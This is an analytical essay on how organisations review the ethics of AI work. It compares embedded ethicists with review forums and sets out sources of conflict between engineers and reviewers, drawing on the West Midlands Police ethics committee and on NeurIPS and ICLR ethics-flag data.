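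The last step seems to matter most. When a workshop had produced concrete objectives in the planning documents, Lange and colleagues found signs of continued attention in later project discussions. Workshops that ended in general discussion usually left few such signs. Even written objectives can be abandoned. A company restructuring changed one team's project soon after the workshop, and the team eventually shelved its objectives. A presentation and an internal website from the same workshop survived and interested neighbouring teams, but that interest doesn't show that any product became safer.

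Most of the 2026 paper by Lange and colleagues is about 24 kinds of failure, drawn from facilitators' notes, interviews and observation of ten workshops. In one workshop, a senior manager defended decisions he had already made and posted his views in the shared chat when everyone was supposed to be thinking alone. Junior staff said almost nothing. The facilitators then collected written answers before discussion and invited junior members to speak by name, and by the afternoon those members were challenging the manager's earlier points. In other workshops, calling on quiet people produced only reluctant, minimal replies, so collecting written answers first is probably the safer practice to copy.

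In another workshop, the lead facilitator made a mistake about how the team's system worked, and several engineers visibly lost interest. A second facilitator with a stronger technical background admitted the mistake and explained why the ethical point still held. The engineers joined in again, though Lange and colleagues say that facilitators could not always recover from such errors. This is a good reason to send two facilitators with different training.

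The facilitators also heard engineers pass responsibility to others with remarks such as "legal would need to weigh in". Sometimes that is correct. A team deciding whether it may keep users' messages should ask a lawyer, and an ethics workshop shouldn't make engineers feel they have to settle the law themselves. But it becomes a problem when nobody then asks the lawyer.

Some engineers expected from the start that ethics would only get in their way. Many of them had recently been through compulsory ethics training or a review whose recommendations were impossible to apply. A badly run forum can therefore make it harder to embed ethicists, because after one pointless review engineers will expect the next ethicist to waste their time too.

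No one knows whether the workshops make products safer. In 2023 Lange and colleagues said they were studying whether the method worked, but the 2026 paper still contains no formal evaluation of outcomes. All its authors worked at Google when they did the research, and three of them own shares in its parent company. They disclose this and describe their findings as hypotheses. They also have no information about teams that declined to take part, which may include those that most needed the workshops.

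### What embedding gives up

The strongest argument for embedding is that an ethicist hears about a decision early, when changing it means editing a document instead of rebuilding a product. Embedding can also build trust. Three of the four participants in Arizona later contacted Schuurbiers with more questions, which people don't often do with an ethics committee.

The same closeness can weaken an ethicist's judgement. Lange and colleagues warn that facilitators who are fluent in engineering may accept the engineers' view of a problem too easily, while those who challenge it may lose credibility. One facilitator described the solution as "earning the right to push back". Someone who has spent months earning that right may be reluctant to risk it on an unpopular objection, particularly if the team's manager also decides on promotions. Embedded university researchers are freer in this respect,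 but they need the laboratory's permission to stay.

How well embedding works also depends on the individual. Conley learned a standard genetics technique in her first laboratory, which won her colleagues' trust and let her ask better questions. Another student took a graduate physics course. These are impressive ways to acquire interactional expertise, but an organisation can't assume its next embedded ethicist will do the same. Fisher and Guston report that laboratories came to expect conversations with the embedded researcher and found it somewhat disruptive when the researcher left. If the ethicist has kept no written record, the team will also lose most of what he or she knows about the project.

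Embedding also takes far more of a specialist's time than a committee review does. Schuurbiers spent 96–144 hours in each laboratory, or 48–72 hours per student project, roughly 10 to 14 times the estimate for a proposal at Stanford. At the same assumed hourly rate, embedding would cost $7,200–10,800 per project.

If a full-time ethicist can follow three teams at once, for 12 weeks each, they can cover about 12 teams a year. Microsoft's programme for sensitive uses received more than 450 submissions in a year, so covering them all at that rate would take almost 40 ethicists. Workshops need fewer specialists but use more of the engineers' time. With an average of about 14 participants, one workshop takes up 14–28 working days in total.

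Finally, an embedded ethicist can't stop a project. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that their workshops cannot resolve conflicts between commercial pressure and social values, and that turning a moral concern into a planning objective may leave it with no effect on the project. For example, a team worried about emotional dependence on its chatbot might promise to "investigate user well-being" and still launch on schedule. Some decisions never reach the team. OpenAI announced adult mode without warning its staff, so an ethicist on the product team could hardly have influenced the announcement.

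### Using both

Embedding suits long projects in which many small decisions add up, especially when the purpose is still changing and the team is willing to talk. It also suits questions that need research, such as whether the people who rate a model's answers are reliable. A committee is better when a project could seriously harm outsiders, when executives have already promised a product, or when many teams need the same rule. It should also take over when the embedded ethicist and the team can't agree. An organisation that can fund only one should probably start with a small committee, since it can at least look at every risky project, and add workshops for teams that ask for them.

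An organisation with both could divide the work like this.

| Stage | Embedded ethicist | Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Helps the team to identify risks | Reviews the plan and sets conditions |
| Development | Attends design meetings and records important decisions | Answers questions that the team can't settle |
| Release | Presents the record and answers questions, without a vote | Advises on the release, or decides if it has that power |
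| After release | Checks whether the team kept its commitments | Reopens the review if the use or the risks have changed |

The four-part protocol would make a good record. For each important decision, the ethicist and an engineer could write a few lines on what the team considered, which alternatives it rejected and what it expected to happen. The forum would then see the team's reasoning as well as the finished design, and a new ethicist could take over without starting again. This would also help with the weakest part of Stanford's process, since somebody close to the project would remember what the researchers had promised.

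Someone outside the team, ideally whoever runs the forum, should pay and appraise the ethicist. Changing teams every year or so would make the ethicist less likely to grow too close to one group, but each move would mean learning a new system, and continuity may matter more on the most dangerous projects.

Engineers may stop speaking freely if they think the ethicist will report every doubt to the forum. The ethicist and the team should therefore agree at the start what will be reported. Ordinary disagreements and half-formed ideas can stay within the team, but serious risks to people outside the project must go to the forum. The ethicist should be able to report these without the manager's permission, after telling the team.

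## Handling disagreement between engineers and non-technical reviewers

A forum that delays a release will annoy some engineers, however tactful its members are. Many of the disagreements are less about values than about timing, knowledge, vocabulary and rewards, and researchers who interview people doing this work keep hearing the same complaints.

Three of the interview studies cover companies. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, spoke to people responsible for ethics across a whole firm. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, and Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied staff who try to put a company's AI principles into practice. Two others cover academic fields that often deal with ethics boards: Amin, Athar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement*, and Sri Ramulu,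 Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*. A newer study of people who build AI systems, by Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues (2025), in *I Hadn't Thought About That*, helps to explain one of the disputes, though it is not about review.

| Study | Interviewees | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17 | Mostly people in charge of ethics at large firms with offices in California |
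| Rakova and colleagues | 26 | Staff of 19 organisations, from law, policy, engineering, product management and other functions |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 | Mostly present or former AI ethics staff, plus four people in machine learning |
| Amin and colleagues | 16 | Members of one research group in the EU |
| Sri Ramulu and colleagues | 24 | Security and privacy researchers, some of whom also review papers or sit on ethics committees |
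| Rizvi and colleagues | 16 | Builders of chatbots, robots and similar systems in the United States |

Nearly everyone quoted in the company studies is on the ethics side, so the engineers' complaints are second-hand. The researchers in the EU group criticise boards whose members had no chance to reply. The company studies also came out between 2019 and 2023, and AI firms have changed a good deal since then, but these studies are still the best evidence available on what people in these jobs argue about.

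### Reviews that come too late or take too long

One researcher told Amin and colleagues that ethics boards "tend to be a bit slow". The group studies how the internet behaves, partly by sending traffic to other people's machines. The board approved one member's project for four months, then for six, then for six more, before it allowed continuous scanning.

Ethics staff in companies complain that teams don't consult them until late in development. Ali and colleagues heard that product teams often asked for advice after training a model and shortly before releasing it, which led to a scramble if anything needed changing. An interviewee with a background in philosophy understood why teams resented major suggestions at that point, but wanted to know why they had gone to ethics review so late.

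Some staff may not consult ethics teams because they don't know whom to ask. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers at large technology companies, and of the six who replied, only one had heard of an AI ethics team at their own firm. Another reason is confidence that they don't need the help. A director told an interviewer that he had never needed his company's fairness team because the company was well managed and ethical problems rarely surfaced. However, academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

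Early contact seems to help with both complaints. Ethics staff reported good experiences when they joined a project while the team was still working out the idea. A few worked at companies where every product began with a compulsory impact assessment, and products rated "sensitive" needed a committee's approval. Most of them liked this arrangement, though they were on the reviewing side. Researchers in the EU group also advised talking to the board very early.

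An early review can't cover problems nobody knows about yet. One of the internet researchers said that a team sometimes discovers only during analysis that it has also recorded personal information. The forum and the team should therefore agree in their first conversation when the second review will happen, so that it is in the project's timetable from the start.

If the forum meets every three months and questions come up at random, a question waits between six and seven weeks on average. A team that releases software every fortnight will have made three releases by then. One member could be on call between meetings to answer small questions within two days and decide which others need the whole forum.

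### Reviewers who do not understand the system

Researchers in the EU group worried more that boards that didn't understand their work would approve it than that they would stop it. One said a board at another institute had no computer scientist and "no idea what we were talking about". Another said most reviewers were doctors, who asked whether anyone was dying and otherwise saw no problem.

An interviewee told Amin and colleagues about a study that tested which websites a government was blocking by making ordinary people's browsers try to load them. According to the interviewee, the review board looked for the kinds of risks that psychology experiments pose, found none and approved the study. But in some countries, trying to visit a blocked site can put a person in serious danger.

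Sri Ramulu and colleagues describe a similar failure. To find out whether someone could slip security flaws into open-source software, researchers experimented on the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, without its developers' consent. They went to their IRB only after peer reviewers told them to, and the board decided that the work did not involve human subjects. A leading security conference accepted the paper, which was withdrawn after an outcry. Sri Ramulu and colleagues also cite earlier work that found boards slow, expensive and short of security expertise, but they add that this may not be true of all boards.

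Non-technical reviewers complain that engineers can use their knowledge to end an argument. A sociologist who is told that a harm "can't happen" cannot easily challenge the claim. Metcalf and colleagues found that people in the industry sometimes presented engineers as the best judges of whether a possible harm was technically realistic, which left the engineers free to dismiss it.

Engineers are sometimes wrong about their own systems. The EU group once scanned a million addresses without knowing that a single misconfigured router was responsible for all of them. The scan overwhelmed the router, and nobody could connect to it. A doctoral student's first active measurement cut the whole institute off from the internet. Another member doubted that a board could judge such work if measurement researchers had trouble judging it.

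Some interviewees suggested panels that mix ethicists with specialists in the field. The group's testing routine is also worth copying, because a reviewer can ask for it without understanding routers. The researchers try the software in a laboratory, then on a volunteer's network, and ask the volunteer whether it caused any trouble. A forum can require the results of a small trial like this before approving a large one.

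A review forum should be careful with a report that nobody complained. One interviewee pointed out that if a network scan crashes a mail server, the operator may restart it and never learn the cause. People harmed by an AI system may also not know what caused the harm. Someone whose job application a model rejected is unlikely to write to the company that trained the model.

### A number or a judgement

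Engineers like requirements they can test. When ethics staff recommended software for comparing a model's performance across groups of people, some engineers asked what score they had to reach. One person interviewed by Ali and colleagues recalled them asking, "Is it 80%? 85%?" The question is fair, because people with deadlines need to know when the work is finished, but often neither the law nor the research specified a score.

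Ethics staff complain that companies demand much stronger proof from them than from anyone else. One doctoral student interned at a company that made its money by keeping people on its platform. His job was to find evidence of harm concrete enough to convince managers that they would lose more money by leaving the product alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong, and the managers didn't have to prove anything to carry on as before.

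In Rakova and colleagues' interviews, most people said no available metric captured the effect of their work, but some thought misleading metrics were the greater danger. Product teams measure things like clicks, new users and lost customers, and ethics staff had to justify themselves in those terms.

A single pass mark can mislead. Suppose a company requires software that transcribes phone calls to be at least 85% accurate. The software gets 95% of words right for callers with a common accent, who make 80% of the calls, and 70% for everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, so it passes, although the other callers would find it close to useless.

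Reviewers should give engineers a more specific request than "make it fair". For a phone system that uses speech recognition, for example, a reviewer could ask for at least 85% accuracy for every large group of callers, because below that level callers have to keep repeating themselves. If the team can't reach 85%, it should come back to the forum, which can then consider other options, such as connecting those callers to a person. This gives the engineers a target they can test, without the reviewers claiming that 85% accuracy is what fairness means.

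There is no direct evidence that such provisional targets reduce conflict. The closest evidence comes from Ali and colleagues' interviews about checklists. Interviewees doubted that a checklist would fix anything on its own, but thought it would alert expert reviewers, who could then have a proper conversation with the team.

### One word with several meanings

Rakova and colleagues noticed that people described the same kind of work differently depending on their jobs. Project managers talked about product life cycles, while lawyers talked about governance guidelines. These differences are harmless when everyone notices them, but they cause trouble when they are hidden by short words that everyone thinks they understand.

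A statistician calls an estimate biased if it is wrong in a consistent direction. A lawyer will want to know whether a system puts a protected group at a disadvantage that the law forbids. A sociologist may call data biased because they accurately record unfair treatment. If a model correctly predicts whom a firm will promote, and the firm has always favoured men, an engineer and a sociologist can disagree about whether the model is biased and both be right.

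The word "risk" causes similar confusion. Metcalf and colleagues found that companies often treated ethics as a matter of legal, financial or reputational risk to themselves. One interviewee said that ethics never makes a company money but "can save you a lot of money". When a manager calls a project low-risk, an ethicist may therefore think it is unlikely to hurt anyone, even though the manager meant only that a lawsuit was unlikely.

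Developers may not notice what a word implies to others. Rizvi and colleagues interviewed developers about "human-like" AI, and nearly all of them had overlooked what the term might suggest to users and other developers about how people should communicate. This matters to autistic people, whom others have often compared to robots. When a developer uses "human-like" to describe a chatbot's quality, an autistic reviewer may see a standard that some people fail to meet.

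Even technical terms need care, and "accurate" is probably the most likely to mislead. Suppose a police force tests a tool on 1,000 people, 20 of whom go on to commit a serious offence. The tool flags 50 people, including 10 of those 20.

| Measure | What it tells the forum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of all 1,000 people whom the tool classified correctly | 95% |
| Precision | The share of the flagged people who went on to offend | 20% |
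| Sensitivity | The share of the offenders whom the tool flagged | 50% |

An engineer who calls this tool 95% accurate is right, but a non-technical reviewer could easily take that to mean that 95% of the people it flags are dangerous, when four out of five are not. A tool that never flagged anybody would be 98% accurate.

The practical remedy is to require the forum's papers to replace the word "bias" with a sentence that says who might be harmed, how, and how anyone would know. For example, "There is a bias risk" becomes "The tool may flag people because officers have searched them often, and we would see this by comparing people with similar convictions."

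Some ethics staff avoid moral language. One told Ali and colleagues that she hardly ever said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. Teams listened, and often her ethical concerns were also product problems, since software that fails for a fifth of its users is a bad product. But this approach stops working when a product is excellent for its buyers and bad for someone else. If an employer might use the stress sensor to watch staff, for example, someone has to say that this would be wrong.

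### Secrets that reviewers need to know

Engineers often have good reasons to withhold information. Amin and colleagues interviewed one researcher who collects records of cyberattacks but never publishes them, because the records could identify the victims' machines. Another was bound by a contract with the company that supplied the data. A third worried that a list of badly protected systems would be "a wonderful target list for the bad guys".

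A reviewer who sees only a summary has to trust the people under review. Secrecy also keeps forums from learning from one another. Metcalf and colleagues note that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, so the industry hears about scandals but not about the decisions that prevented others. Ali and colleagues ran into secrecy in their own research. They approached more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who refused mentioned confidentiality agreements or advice from their company's lawyers.

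Sometimes the information has been lost rather than kept secret. The intern who looked for evidence of harm had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams. He couldn't find out what others had already tried, and ethics staff lost contacts they had spent months building.

The EU group's members keep sensitive data on their own servers and give access only to named people, which suggests a compromise. A company could let two or three forum members read the test results on its premises once they have signed a confidentiality agreement that still allows them to report lawbreaking. They could then tell the other members whether the summary was fair. If the company refuses, the forum should state in its advice what it could not see. If the forum, rather than the product team, kept a short record of past reviews, that record would survive the next reorganisation.

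### Rewards for launching

An interviewee told Metcalf and colleagues that technology workers are rewarded for revenue, for "launching things" and for clicks. Engineers can reasonably complain that a reviewer who asks for a month's delay doesn't have to explain the missed target. Delaying a good product can also hurt users. People told Ali and colleagues that product teams were mostly friendly to ethics staff but were under pressure to launch and said they had no time.

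Ethics staff often do the work unpaid. Of the 26 people in Rakova and colleagues' study, 11 did it on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Volunteers struggled to fit the work into their performance reviews. A few interviewees described stress, and some had left their organisations by the time the paper was finished, although the reasons are not known.

Ali and colleagues think the greatest drawback is the personal risk of speaking up. In companies without a formal process, someone who sees a problem just before a launch has to decide whether to object, and may lack the rank to stop the launch and any protection afterwards. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to end up as the whistle-blower. Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds, who were often the most committed to the work and had experienced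 discrimination themselves. Many people declined to be interviewed, so it is hard to tell how common these experiences are.

Some interviewees wanted companies to include ethics among the few measures they use to judge success, though nobody in the study reported that a chief executive had agreed. Changing the plan for a single project is easier. Product managers control a team's time and money, so they should set aside both at the start for review and for fixes such as relabelling data, so that this work doesn't count as a delay. Some staff also argue that a problem costs less to fix before launch than after it, but this argument is much less persuasive when the harm wouldn't become public.

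The forum should deliver bad news under the chair's name, rather than leaving it to the junior employee who noticed the problem. Managers should also give credit in performance reviews for time spent on forum reviews, including to engineers who report a fault in their own product.

Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop in which 13 groups of four to six people discussed a fictional AI company. Several groups wanted individuals and committees at many levels to be able to stop a system without being overruled. That would protect cautious employees, but it would also let any one of them end a project by mistake. The participants had a strong interest in responsible AI, and a group of product managers would probably have recommended something else.

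### The West Midlands Police committee

The data ethics committee of West Midlands Police, in England, is unusual because it publishes most of its papers. An internal team, the Data Analytics Lab, builds tools for the force. The committee advises the chief constable and the elected police and crime commissioner, who oversees the force, on the ethical questions these tools raise, according to the commissioner's *West Midlands Police's Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (2019). Its members include lay people, police representatives, and academics in law, computer science and philosophy. It meets every three months and has no budget or powers of its own.

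At the second formal meeting, in July 2019, the data team reported on a model for managing people who had already committed offences. A chief inspector who led the force's work on managing offenders also came to answer questions (minutes, West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, 2019). This was good practice, because data scientists can explain what a score means but may not know what an officer will do with it.

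The best-known dispute was about the tool for predicting serious violence that the force suspended in 2020, which Wired reported on in August of that year. The tool came from a project called the National Data Analytics Solution. It scored people already known to the police on how likely they were to commit their first serious offence with a gun or knife in the next two years. Its developers at first claimed a precision of up to 75%, but then found a coding error in the training data and told the committee about it in March 2020. With the error corrected, precision was 14–19% in the West Midlands and 9–18% in West Yorkshire, the other force involved.

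In July 2020 the committee unanimously refused to support further development of the tool in its existing form. Work on that version stopped, and no officer used it in an operation. The developers had found the error themselves, and the committee's contribution was to judge the corrected numbers. Of every 100 people the tool flagged in the West Midlands, more than 80 would not have gone on to commit such an offence. Some engineers might still have considered the tool useful, since serious violence is rare and even a precision of 15% can be far better than chance, but whether that precision justifies police attention to the other 85 people is a non-technical question.

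The committee's papers also record smaller disagreements. In comments from March 2020 (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, 2020), a member welcomed the growing rapport with the national project but repeatedly urged it to start consulting the public and to be more open, as the force's own lab had begun to do. The document sets members' comments beside written replies, which makes it obvious when a reply doesn't answer the comment. Any forum could adopt this simple practice. The committee also has a tracker that lists its questions and recommendations for each project.

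Getting the right people to attend remained difficult. In March 2024, when the committee was five years old, the chair asked whether a senior police representative would attend future meetings and was told that someone should suggest it to the force (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 27.03.2024*, 2024).

For *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (2024), Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues studied the committee for six months. Unlike the other researchers, they heard from both sides, in 26 interviews with committee members, data scientists, police and people from the community. They concluded that such a committee can make police AI more valid and responsible and improve officers' understanding of the issues, but only if it has a clear role and visible support from the chief constable. Members also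 need time to understand the technical and legal side of the work, some of them must genuinely represent the community, and working officers have to explain how they will use the tool.

They also recommend discussing benefits and harms together. The police have a duty to protect the public, and a committee that talks only about privacy will seem to them to have forgotten that duty. They also warn forces that many of the questions have no clear answer, such as when it is proportionate to use data about people who were only ever suspects.

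Marion Oswald, who led the research, has chaired the committee since it began. She therefore knows it better than any outsider could, but interviewees may have been reluctant to tell her team it was a waste of time. The report is a preliminary study, and its careful conditions are a better guide than *Police use of AI more responsible*, a press release in which her own university, Northumbria, claims that the model has "transformed" officers' understanding.

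### When lawyers and ethicists disagree

Ethics reviewers don't all agree with each other, though engineers sometimes talk about "the ethics people" as if they did. Stanford's panellists argued about how strict to be, and lawyers and ethicists have particular reasons to differ.

In the West Midlands papers of March 2020, a committee member wanted someone to reassess a project's legal guidance, and to get outside advice if the guidance's author worked for the police. The project appears to be one on modern slavery. The reply confirmed that the guidance came from the joint legal service of the West Midlands and Staffordshire forces. It added that there was no known precedent for seeking outside advice, and that it was unclear what a separate opinion would achieve.

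Both sides had a point. Another comment in the same document praised the guidance for considering whether the project was proportionate, so the lawyer was evidently not just looking for a way to say yes. Police lawyers also know police law, and a second opinion takes time and money. But the force is their client. If it asks whether it may lawfully use a database, they will answer that question and may have no reason to mention that the use would be lawful but unkind, or that the people in the database would have an arguable case against the force.

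One interviewee told Metcalf and colleagues that as companies mature, responsibility for ethics moves up to boards, executives and chief lawyers, who are motivated by care for the company. They described ethics as doing the right thing when the wrong thing is "possible or easy and legal". A researcher in Amin and colleagues' study had never seen an ethics board take a strong stand, and thought that boards existed to make concerns go away. That is one person's experience, but people are likely to suspect a forum run by the legal department of having the same purpose.

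Non-engineers can also disagree with each other because two good aims conflict. A sociologist may want to check whether a product works equally well for every ethnic group, but can't if the company doesn't record ethnicity. Rakova and colleagues heard that a lack of such data had prevented some evaluations. A privacy lawyer will be uneasy about collecting the data, and some people told Ali and colleagues that a law forcing every platform to collect it could make matters worse. Testing the product with paid volunteers who agree to give their ethnicity would largely address both concerns.

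In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had added a check for "sensitive topics" to its review of research papers that year. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before working on subjects such as face analysis or software that sorts people by race, gender or politics. In at least three cases, according to Reuters, Google asked researchers not to show its technology in a negative light. A senior manager told the researchers behind a paper on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Some researchers at the company, including Margaret Mitchell, who helped lead the company's ethical AI team, feared that Google was interfering with important studies of harm.

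Earlier that month, Mitchell's colleague Timnit Gebru had left Google in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Reuters could not establish whether her paper had gone through the sensitive topics check. People Ali and colleagues interviewed later still cited her departure as evidence of the risk that ethics staff run.

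Google declined to comment on the Reuters report, but Jeff Dean, then its head of AI, had already defended the company's handling of Gebru's paper. He said that reviewers had received one day's notice instead of the two weeks the company required, and that the paper ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said Google supported research on AI ethics and was working to improve its review process.

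A company is entitled to check papers for trade secrets, and leaving out relevant research weakens a paper. An author can at least answer objections like Dean's by adding the missing studies or explaining why they don't matter, but can't do the same with an instruction to sound positive, which concerns the company's reputation rather than whether the paper is right. The three departments in the sensitive topics check all exist to serve the company, so authors had reason to doubt that anyone in the process represented the public.

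A forum can keep these interests apart with a few rules. Lawyers should state in their advice who their client is and what the client asked. If a project could harm outsiders, the forum should also ask a lawyer who doesn't work for the organisation what rights those outsiders have. Reviewers of a research paper should be able to require the authors to remove a secret or correct an error, provided they give their reasons in writing, but they should leave the tone to the authors. Public relations staff can also read the paper, preferably after it is finished.

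## Checking whether the forum changes the work

A forum can reply promptly and have few quarrels without changing any project. Its organisers could judge it by how many cases it reviews, whether people are satisfied with it, whether projects change, or how much harm it prevents. Each of these is harder to show than the one before, which probably explains why organisations publish the number of cases much more often than the harm prevented.

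### From cases reviewed to harm avoided

Activity is easy to count, but the counts are hard to interpret. At NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, peer reviewers can raise an ethics flag, a formal request that a paper be examined for ethical problems. In 2023 they flagged 502 papers, up from 474 the year before, but the share of submissions flagged fell from 4.37% to 3.77%. The chairs of the ethics review took the falling rate, especially among papers on datasets, as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. They may be right, but reviewers may also have been busier, or put off by a new rule that made many of them name a specific area of concern. The chairs could also have read a rising rate as progress, because it would have suggested that reviewers were more alert. Even the 2022 count is uncertain, since *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review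 Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) put it at 500 rather than 474.

Measuring satisfaction requires a survey, and the answers depend on who replies and what they want from a review. Stanford's finding that 58% of respondents thought the review had influenced their project counts as a satisfaction measure, because the researchers were judging themselves. A team may also like a review because it was short and found nothing. Surveys rarely include the people a project might harm.

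To show that a review changes projects, someone has to compare the team's plan from before the review with what the team eventually did, and decide whether the difference matters. They also need some idea of what the team would have done without the review.

Avoided harm is the hardest effect to show, because it means counting events that didn't happen. Medicine has had ethics committees for decades and still can't measure how much harm they prevent. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the US government's audit office, GAO, says that the agencies overseeing about 2,300 of these boards had not assessed how well they protect people, partly because nobody had validated a way to measure it. GAO had already reported in 1996 that little data directly measured the boards' effectiveness, although it thought oversight had made serious abuses less likely. After the 2023 report, officials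 consulted experts on several possible measures. GAO then closed its recommendation as implemented, even though the agencies had not adopted any of the measures.

Rosenfeld (2020), in *Managing What You Can't Measure*, points out that no system records how often research harms people, and that attributing the harm to an IRB would be difficult even if one did. Simple comparisons can also mislead. Coleman and Bouësseau (2008), in *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?*, note that injuries might rise after a country sets up a committee because researchers have begun studying more serious diseases, where patients may reasonably accept more risk.

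Detecting a reduction in rare harms also takes a very large sample. Suppose that 2% of projects would cause serious harm within five years, and that a forum halves this. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 2,300 projects with a forum and 2,300 without one, by the method explained below. Most forums should therefore concentrate on checking whether projects change, which is necessary for preventing harm but does not prove that harm was prevented.

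### What authors did after an ethics flag

The best evidence on changes to AI research comes from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, which publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those for rejected papers. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 with an ethics flag. Of these, 1,857 had been withdrawn or rejected. The researchers wanted to know what happened to such papers once the reviewers who had raised concerns no longer had power over the authors.

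The later versions were hard to find because authors often change a paper's title, abstract or co-authors. The researchers searched a database of publications, ranked 6,618 candidates by similarity and kept the 601 best matches. They read each pair of papers and confirmed 446 resubmissions.

For each pair, they found the ethical concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. "Procedures" includes consent, access to data, release and oversight. "Methods" covers data, models, evaluations and experimental design. If a reviewer objected that a dataset showed people who had never agreed to appear in it, a new paragraph about privacy would count as a change of wording. Asking those people for consent would change the procedures, and removing them from the dataset would change the methods.

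| Change related to the flag | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None that the researchers could see | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

The last three rows add up to 76 papers, or 17%. The changes to these papers included removing identifying details, obtaining consent or ethics approval, restricting access to data, and adding safety evaluations. The 153 changes of wording may have been worthwhile, since a paper should state its limits, but they did not help the people in the datasets.

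Four researchers coded the papers and met regularly to keep their labels consistent, though they don't report how often they agreed. Distinguishing wording from substance sometimes takes judgement, so the 17% could move by a few points if other people coded the same papers.

Nishi and colleagues also read the complete review histories of 25 papers. Authors often replied to ethical criticism at length and conceded part of it while reviewers could still raise their scores. After a rejection, some of these concessions disappeared from the next version. In most cases only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern, so new reviewers might well not mention it.

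The three authors interviewed mostly described review as a hurdle to publication. One saw it mainly as a way to filter out papers, and another compared it to a coin flip. The third cut the part reviewers disliked, but also recruited 5,000 people for another round of data labelling. Three interviews from 25 invitations can suggest why authors behave this way, but are too few to show how many think the same.

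### How far to trust the 17%

The study leaves out projects that authors abandoned. It found no later version of 1,411 of the 1,857 rejected or withdrawn papers. Most of their authors probably had ordinary reasons for giving up or not having published again yet. But if one in twenty dropped a project because of the flag, that would be about 70 projects, almost as many as the 76 that changed. Abandoning a dangerous project is also a bigger change than removing some names from a dataset.

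It also doesn't cover the other 641 flagged papers, most of which ICLR presumably accepted. Reviewers and organisers have more influence over accepted papers. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, by Bengio, Raji and colleagues, reports that NeurIPS accepted eight papers that year on condition that they address ethical problems, and that all eight eventually got in. The organisers rejected a ninth because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes in time.

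Some flags are mistaken and call for no change. At NeurIPS in 2022, 103 of the 419 flagged papers in the main part of the conference had no apparent ethical problem. If a quarter of the ICLR flags were also baseless, and none of the 76 changed papers was among them, the share of justified flags that led to a real change would still be only about 23%.

The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. Authors revise rejected papers anyway, and some of the 76 might have added a safety evaluation even if they hadn't been flagged. Coding the resubmissions of similar unflagged papers would help, preferably with coders who didn't know which papers had been flagged. If 10% of the unflagged papers had made similar changes, the flags would account for only about 7 of the 17 percentage points.

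An ethics flag also comes after the research is finished, so 17% does not predict what a forum that reviews work earlier will achieve. The more useful result for a forum is that people drop promises once nobody can check them.

Nishi and colleagues propose requiring authors to tell the next conference, in confidence, about any earlier flag and whether they changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess the paper without seeing the old review. This is fair to authors because a mistaken flag would not bind the new conference. A company could use the same rule for a project that a team withdraws from review and brings back six months later under another name.

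### How consistent reviewers are

A team is more likely to act on a concern if it thinks another set of reviewers would have raised it too. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS tested how well reviewers agree by giving 882 papers to two independent committees each. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that one committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of less than one, so the flags were not purely random. But a paper flagged by one committee had only about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other. The committees agreed much better on quality, with each accepting about half of the papers the other accepted.

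The ethics reviewers who examined the flagged papers were more consistent. Bengio and colleagues report that at least one reviewer saw no ethical issue in 61% of the papers with two ethics reviews, and that the two reviewers disagreed in 42% of these cases. They therefore disagreed on about 26% of all papers with two ethics reviews, whereas two people tossing coins would disagree on half. Much of the trouble seems to arise earlier, when reviewers with little guidance decide what to flag. Some flagged papers because the results were badly presented, while others missed work on generating faces and voices, which the organisers later found with a keyword search. A forum that relies on triage could run a similar search over the submissions it has cleared.

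Research ethics committees have the same problem, despite more experience and more detailed rules. In England, the Health Research Authority coordinates 67 committees and sometimes sends the same real study to many of them. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analysed the minutes from two of these exercises and from a third test run by the researchers behind a real trial.

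| Study under review | Committees | Different concerns raised | Average share of a committee's concerns that at least half the committees raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 130 | 23% |
| Boxes for babies who sleep beside their parents | 20 | 87 | 35% |
| Blood transfusions for premature babies | 12 | Not stated | 32% |

So roughly two-thirds or more of the concerns a typical committee raised would not have come up at most of the others. The measure is crude because it depends on the quality of the minutes and how finely the researchers divided the concerns. In the first two exercises, the committees also knew it was a test and couldn't question the researchers. Decisions differed too. Six of the 15 committees rejected the herbal medicine study and nine gave a provisional opinion, and the minutes don't make clear why.

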